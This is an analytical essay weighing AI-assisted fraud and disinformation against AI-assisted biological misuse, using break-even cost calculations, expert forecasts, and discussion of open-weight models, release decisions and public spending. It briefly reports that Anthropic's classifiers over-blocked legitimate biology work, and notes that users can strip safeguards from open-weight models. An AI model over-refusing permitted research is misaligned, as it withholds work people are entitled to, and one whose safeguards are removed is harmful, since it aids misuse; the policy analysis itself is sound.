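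The reader accepted that the study had not tested this, but expected the emails to get past filters at least as well as human-written ones. The reader also thought open models were riskier, because nobody can detect misuse once a user has removed the safeguards. One of Kapoor's colleagues disagreed, arguing that only the link or attachment in a phishing email is malicious and the model never receives it, so even a closed model can't be made to refuse to write such emails without also refusing marketers. The response was that a company running a model can see all of a customer's requests and compare them with other customers'.

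Both sides were partly right. The filter in Braunschweig missed nearly every email, as the reader expected, but that is only one filter. Leading commercial models wrote convincing phishing emails for Heiding and colleagues, which supports the view of Kapoor's colleague. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have since caught many scammers through their patterns of use, so closed models have an advantage, though mostly after misuse has begun.

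### How likely would an AI-caused pandemic have to be?

Fraud costs money every year, while an AI-assisted pandemic may never happen. To compare them, we can ask how much AI would have to raise the yearly chance of a pandemic for the average cost to equal the cost of AI-related fraud. The calculation below is an illustration, not an estimate of either risk. If the fraud costs *F* a year and a pandemic costs *C*, the break-even increase in probability is:

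*p* = *F* / *C*

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) cites an estimate that Covid-19 would reduce world economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. For *C*, the table uses a rounder, more cautious figure of $10 trillion.

| Fraud figure | Cost per year | Break-even increase in yearly probability | One extra pandemic every |
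|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the FBI that mention AI | $0.9 billion | 0.009% | 11,000 years |
| The same, adjusted for under-reporting | $6.3 billion | 0.06% | 1,600 years |
| All online crime reported to the FBI | $21 billion | 0.2% | 480 years |
| The same, adjusted for under-reporting | $148 billion | 1.5% | 67 years |

If AI raises the yearly chance of a pandemic by more than the figure in the third column, biological misuse costs more on average. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that each year there is about a 1% chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19 occurring without anyone causing it. To match the losses in the complaints that mention AI, a model would only have to raise that chance to 1.009%.

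The adjusted figures come from the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026). The group multiplied reported losses by 7.1 because about 14% of fraud victims in a 2017 government survey had told law enforcement. This multiplier is crude, because people who lose their savings are probably more likely to report it than people who lose $50. But some studies find that only 4% to 5% of victims report fraud, which would make the multiplier 20 to 25. *As Trump Administration Dismantles CFPB, Consumers Face Rising Scams* cites a higher official estimate of American fraud losses, $195.9 billion, which would put the break-even at about 2%.

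The comparison is also lopsided because it sets losses reported by Americans against a loss to the whole world. If AI-related fraud worldwide were four times the American figure, the first break-even would rise from 0.009% to 0.036%. But $10 trillion leaves out most of the harm of a pandemic. Glennerster and colleagues cite 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19 and at least $10 trillion in lost future earnings from school closures. They value a life at $1.3 million, a global average. Even with the lowest death toll, the total is about $33 trillion, which cuts the first break-even from 0.009% to 0.003% and the third to 0.06%.

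### How much of each harm does AI cause?

The $0.9 billion includes all losses in cases that mention AI, even any that would have happened without it. If AI caused only a tenth of those losses, the first break-even falls to 0.0009%. If AI were responsible for a quarter of all reported online crime, the break-even would be about 0.05%.

AI's share of the pandemic risk matters just as much. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. After respondents learned the results of the laboratory trial with beginners, their median answer was 0.2%.

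If each outbreak cost $10 trillion, a 0.2% chance of one each year would mean an average loss of $20 billion a year. That is almost the same as the $21 billion in online crime losses that Americans reported, so the comparison depends on which harm AI causes a larger share of. The next table shows the average yearly loss from AI for different shares and outbreak sizes.

| AI's share of the harm | Reported American online crime | Outbreaks costing $1 trillion | Outbreaks costing $10 trillion | Outbreaks costing $33 trillion |
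|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.2 billion | $0.02 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 5% | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| 25% | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $17 billion |

AI's share of online crime may differ from its share of the outbreak risk. If AI causes 5% of online crime but only 1% of the outbreak risk, fraud costs more in every column. If it causes 1% of online crime and 25% of the outbreak risk, outbreaks cost more in every column. The $1 trillion column is especially relevant because the forecast counts outbreaks that cause at least that much damage, and many of them would be much smaller than Covid-19. The forecast also includes laboratory accidents, in which a language model may have played no part.

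The median also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed. Before they saw the trial results, the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. At $10 trillion per outbreak, that is $0.5 billion to $100 billion a year. The range narrowed considerably after they learned the results and saw each other's forecasts, though closer agreement doesn't mean the forecasts are right.

Forecasting how much a more capable model would add to the risk is harder still. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. They thought it would rise to 1.5% if a model matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected this to happen only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already matched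 the team by April 2025.

Taken literally, those answers mean that the risk is already five times the baseline. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group some months later, the median answer was still 0.3% before the group saw the trial results. Although the question was also slightly different, it seems that experts may find a test result more alarming when asked to imagine it than once it has happened.

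### Why disinformation has no comparable figure

Nobody can work out a similar break-even for disinformation, because there is no credible value for *F*. An estimate would require the number of people AI misled, what they did differently as a result, and how much harm that caused. Researchers have measured changes in stated beliefs and sometimes in small actions, such as signing a petition, but they haven't measured what people went on to do in a real campaign, or the harm that resulted.

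Even with complete data, it would be hard to put a price on disinformation that changed an election. People agree that a stolen pension is a loss, but they disagree about whether a particular election result was one, so an economist would have to decide which government would have been better. The economist could instead count the damage to a fair process, but that damage has no market price.

The average could also be misleading, because small shifts in votes change the result only in very close elections. Most of the expected harm may therefore come from a few rare cases, which would make election interference more like biological misuse than fraud. The lack of a figure does not justify treating the harm as zero.

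### How much weight should severity carry?

People who put biology first usually point to how bad the worst outcome could be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He cites its destructive potential and the difficulty of defending against it. He is particularly worried about unskilled people, who might gain the most from AI.

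The break-even calculation probably gives severity too little weight. It treats a $10 trillion disaster every 11,000 years as equal to losing $0.9 billion every year. A large economy can easily absorb the annual loss, but the disaster could overwhelm hospitals and governments all at once, so most people would pay extra to avoid it.

The worst cases also matter more than an average suggests. Glennerster and colleagues put the expected cost of future pandemics at $712 billion a year, but they assumed that none would be deadlier than the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu. When they removed that limit, the figure more than doubled, to about $1.5 trillion. Both figures are based on epidemics since 1600, and a pathogen deliberately made more dangerous might cause a worse epidemic than any in that record.

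But severity has to be multiplied by probability, and people who have studied the probability disagree enormously about it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses forecasts of a genetically engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The median biosecurity expert gave it about a 10% chance. Roughly nine in ten superforecasters gave a lower figure, and some gave practically zero. The laboratory trial also gives some reason to doubt Amodei's concern about unskilled people, at least for the models of mid-2025. Severity is a good reason to take precautions even when the evidence is weak, but it isn't evidence of how likely the disaster is or how much a model adds to the risk.

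### Can people learn from their mistakes?

Defenders get constant feedback from fraud, but they might get no warning of an engineered epidemic before the disaster happens. Developers also can't correct the release of a dangerous open-weight model, which, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, has "no undo button".

The absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is fairly good evidence against a high risk of catastrophe, so *Beyond the Binary* goes slightly too far when it warns that this absence is not evidence of safety. If the risk had been 50% a year, the chance of three years in a row without a catastrophe would have been only 12.5%. But if the risk were 1% a year, that chance would be 97%, so the absence is almost no evidence against the much smaller risks in the break-even calculation.

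The contrast with fraud is real but easy to exaggerate. Feedback is useful only if someone acts on it, and yearly losses reported to the FBI have tripled since 2021, according to the Consumer Federation of America. Biology also has some practice runs. Natural outbreaks test hospitals and vaccine production, and trials with harmless organisms show which laboratory steps models can help with.

### Is biology easier to defend?

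A company can block help with a known pathogen without bothering most of its users, but it can't block help with friendly emails that way. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) proposed going further by keeping the most dangerous research out of training data. Its preliminary assessment was that removing less than 1% of the publications in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk and hinder only future research in the affected fields.

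In practice, it has been harder to keep the drawbacks of these safeguards that small. A model that can search the web may find papers that were not in its training data. Anthropic's classifiers also blocked so much legitimate biology that the company had to loosen them. Most users never notice these safeguards, but some of those who do are working on vaccines and treatments.

Open-weight models are a bigger weakness in the argument. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model the company released in August 2025. On practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that no current safeguard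 protects reliably once people can download and alter a model.

Experts think defences could work. In the study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With two measures in place, the estimate dropped to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase from AI. The first measure was to keep frontier models closed and protect them against attempts to get around their safeguards, and the second was to legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Only the second would still work against someone who already has a capable open-weight model.

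Open models also create a problem for marginal-risk analysis. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats a model as adding minimal risk if it only repeats what other tools can already do cheaply. But if each of ten successive models makes an attempt 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, each increase may look small, while together they multiply the chance of success by about 2.6. Companies can avoid this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does when it asks whether a harm was possible with the tools of about 2021.

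### The case for putting deception first

Fraud is already happening, so nobody has to forecast it. According to the Consumer Federation of America, people over 60 reported losing $7.7 billion to online crime in 2025, more than a third of the total and an average of $38,500 per report. Society can recover from such losses, but a retired person may never earn back lost savings. The figures also leave out the people whom gangs hold captive to write scam messages.

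These facts are a strong reason to fight fraud but a weaker one to restrict models. Scammers would probably have taken most of the money anyway, so withholding a new model might prevent only a small part of the harm. Counting the full $21 billion as a cost of AI is a mistake, like counting every natural pandemic as a biological attack.

There is also much more evidence of people using models for deception than for biological weapons, partly because deception leaves more traces. A scam has a victim who may complain, and a propagandist has to publish something. A person planning a biological attack has strong reason to stay silent until it happens. The difference in evidence should make us more confident that AI-assisted fraud is a real problem, but it doesn't show which harm is larger.

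### Could deception make other disasters worse?

A more ambitious argument is that deception weakens the response to every other danger. People who distrust health officials may refuse a vaccine, and voters misled by propaganda may elect a government that neglects preparation. If so, someone who cares mainly about pandemics should care about disinformation too.

Glennerster and colleagues allow for part of this. When they estimate the benefit of producing vaccines faster, they include the risk that many people won't want them. They don't estimate how much of that reluctance comes from deception, let alone from AI, but their figures are enough for another illustration. Suppose that AI-assisted deception makes every pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 cost 1% more. With a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic and a cost of $10 trillion, the expected yearly loss is:

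1% × 1% × $10 trillion = $1 billion

This is slightly more than the losses in complaints that mention AI, and is equivalent to adding 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic. A small effect can matter this much because it would apply to natural pandemics as well as deliberate ones, and natural ones seem to be more common.

The argument is logically sound, but nobody knows whether the effect is 1%, 0.01%, or negative. Conversations with a model can shift attitudes substantially, so a propagandist could probably talk some people out of a vaccine. But most false content reaches few people, and arguments had little effect when a chatbot slipped them into everyday use. Health services can also use models to answer people's doubts, much as researchers have used them to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. If models persuade more people to accept a vaccine than to refuse one,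 they will improve the response.

Many other things weaken the response to a pandemic, such as overcrowded hospitals and slow vaccine production. Deception deserves priority on these grounds only if it does more damage than those problems or costs less to reduce.

### What should stop a model's release?

A company should hold back a release when the possible harm is severe, the model would add to it, and acting later would be too late. Biological misuse fits this description best. The evidence that models help beginners is weak, but a company that waits for proof may not have it until an epidemic has started. Blocking known pathogens is also a modest precaution compared with not releasing the model.

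Ordinary phishing doesn't justify holding back a closed model, because criminals already have models that write good emails. A model's ability to run whole scams would be a better reason to delay it, especially if the developer planned to release its weights.

Marginal risk alone can't settle these decisions. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of releasing a model or the downsides of withholding it. The framework also covers only dangers that people have already thought of.

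### Where should public money go?

Governments should ask how much harm an extra dollar would prevent, which a comparison of total losses doesn't show. Glennerster and colleagues examine a programme that would let the world produce enough vaccine for 70% of its population within six months of a new pandemic. It would cost $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year after that. They estimate that it would be worth over $500 billion more than waiting until a pandemic arrives, and that the United States would gain about $61 billion even if it paid for a programme of its own.

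The risk estimates behind this case for spending come from past epidemics, so the case doesn't depend on AI. Someone who thinks language models add nothing to the danger should still support the programme, and any added danger makes it a better investment. The programme also needs public money, because companies can't charge high enough prices in an emergency to pay for factories that may stand idle for decades.

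Many of the best defences against fraud depend more on rules than on money. Britain's refund requirement makes banks bear part of the loss. According to the Consumer Federation of America, members of both US parties have proposed a law that would require online platforms to verify their advertisers. Police and victim support still need funding, but governments don't have to take it from vaccine programmes.

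### What should researchers study?

Research is most useful where a result could change a decision, which isn't always where the potential harm is greatest. After the laboratory trial, for example, 26 of the 65 people who answered the follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. If a repeat in 2026 found that models made beginners five times as likely to succeed, the median forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters don't expect this, and predict that about 7% of beginners with newer models would finish, so a result of 25% would be a serious warning.

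Deception is easier to study directly than biological misuse. Fraud is common, many attempts end in a payment that a bank can trace, and researchers can test defences without helping anyone build a weapon. But the most important figure, how much extra money people lose because of AI, is still missing. Banks and AI companies could begin to estimate it by comparing scams that used a model with similar scams that did not, and tracking both through to payment. A bank could also delay a random sample of suspicious transfers and find out within months how many thefts the delay prevents. No ethical experiment could measure as directly how often a model would help someone start an epidemic.
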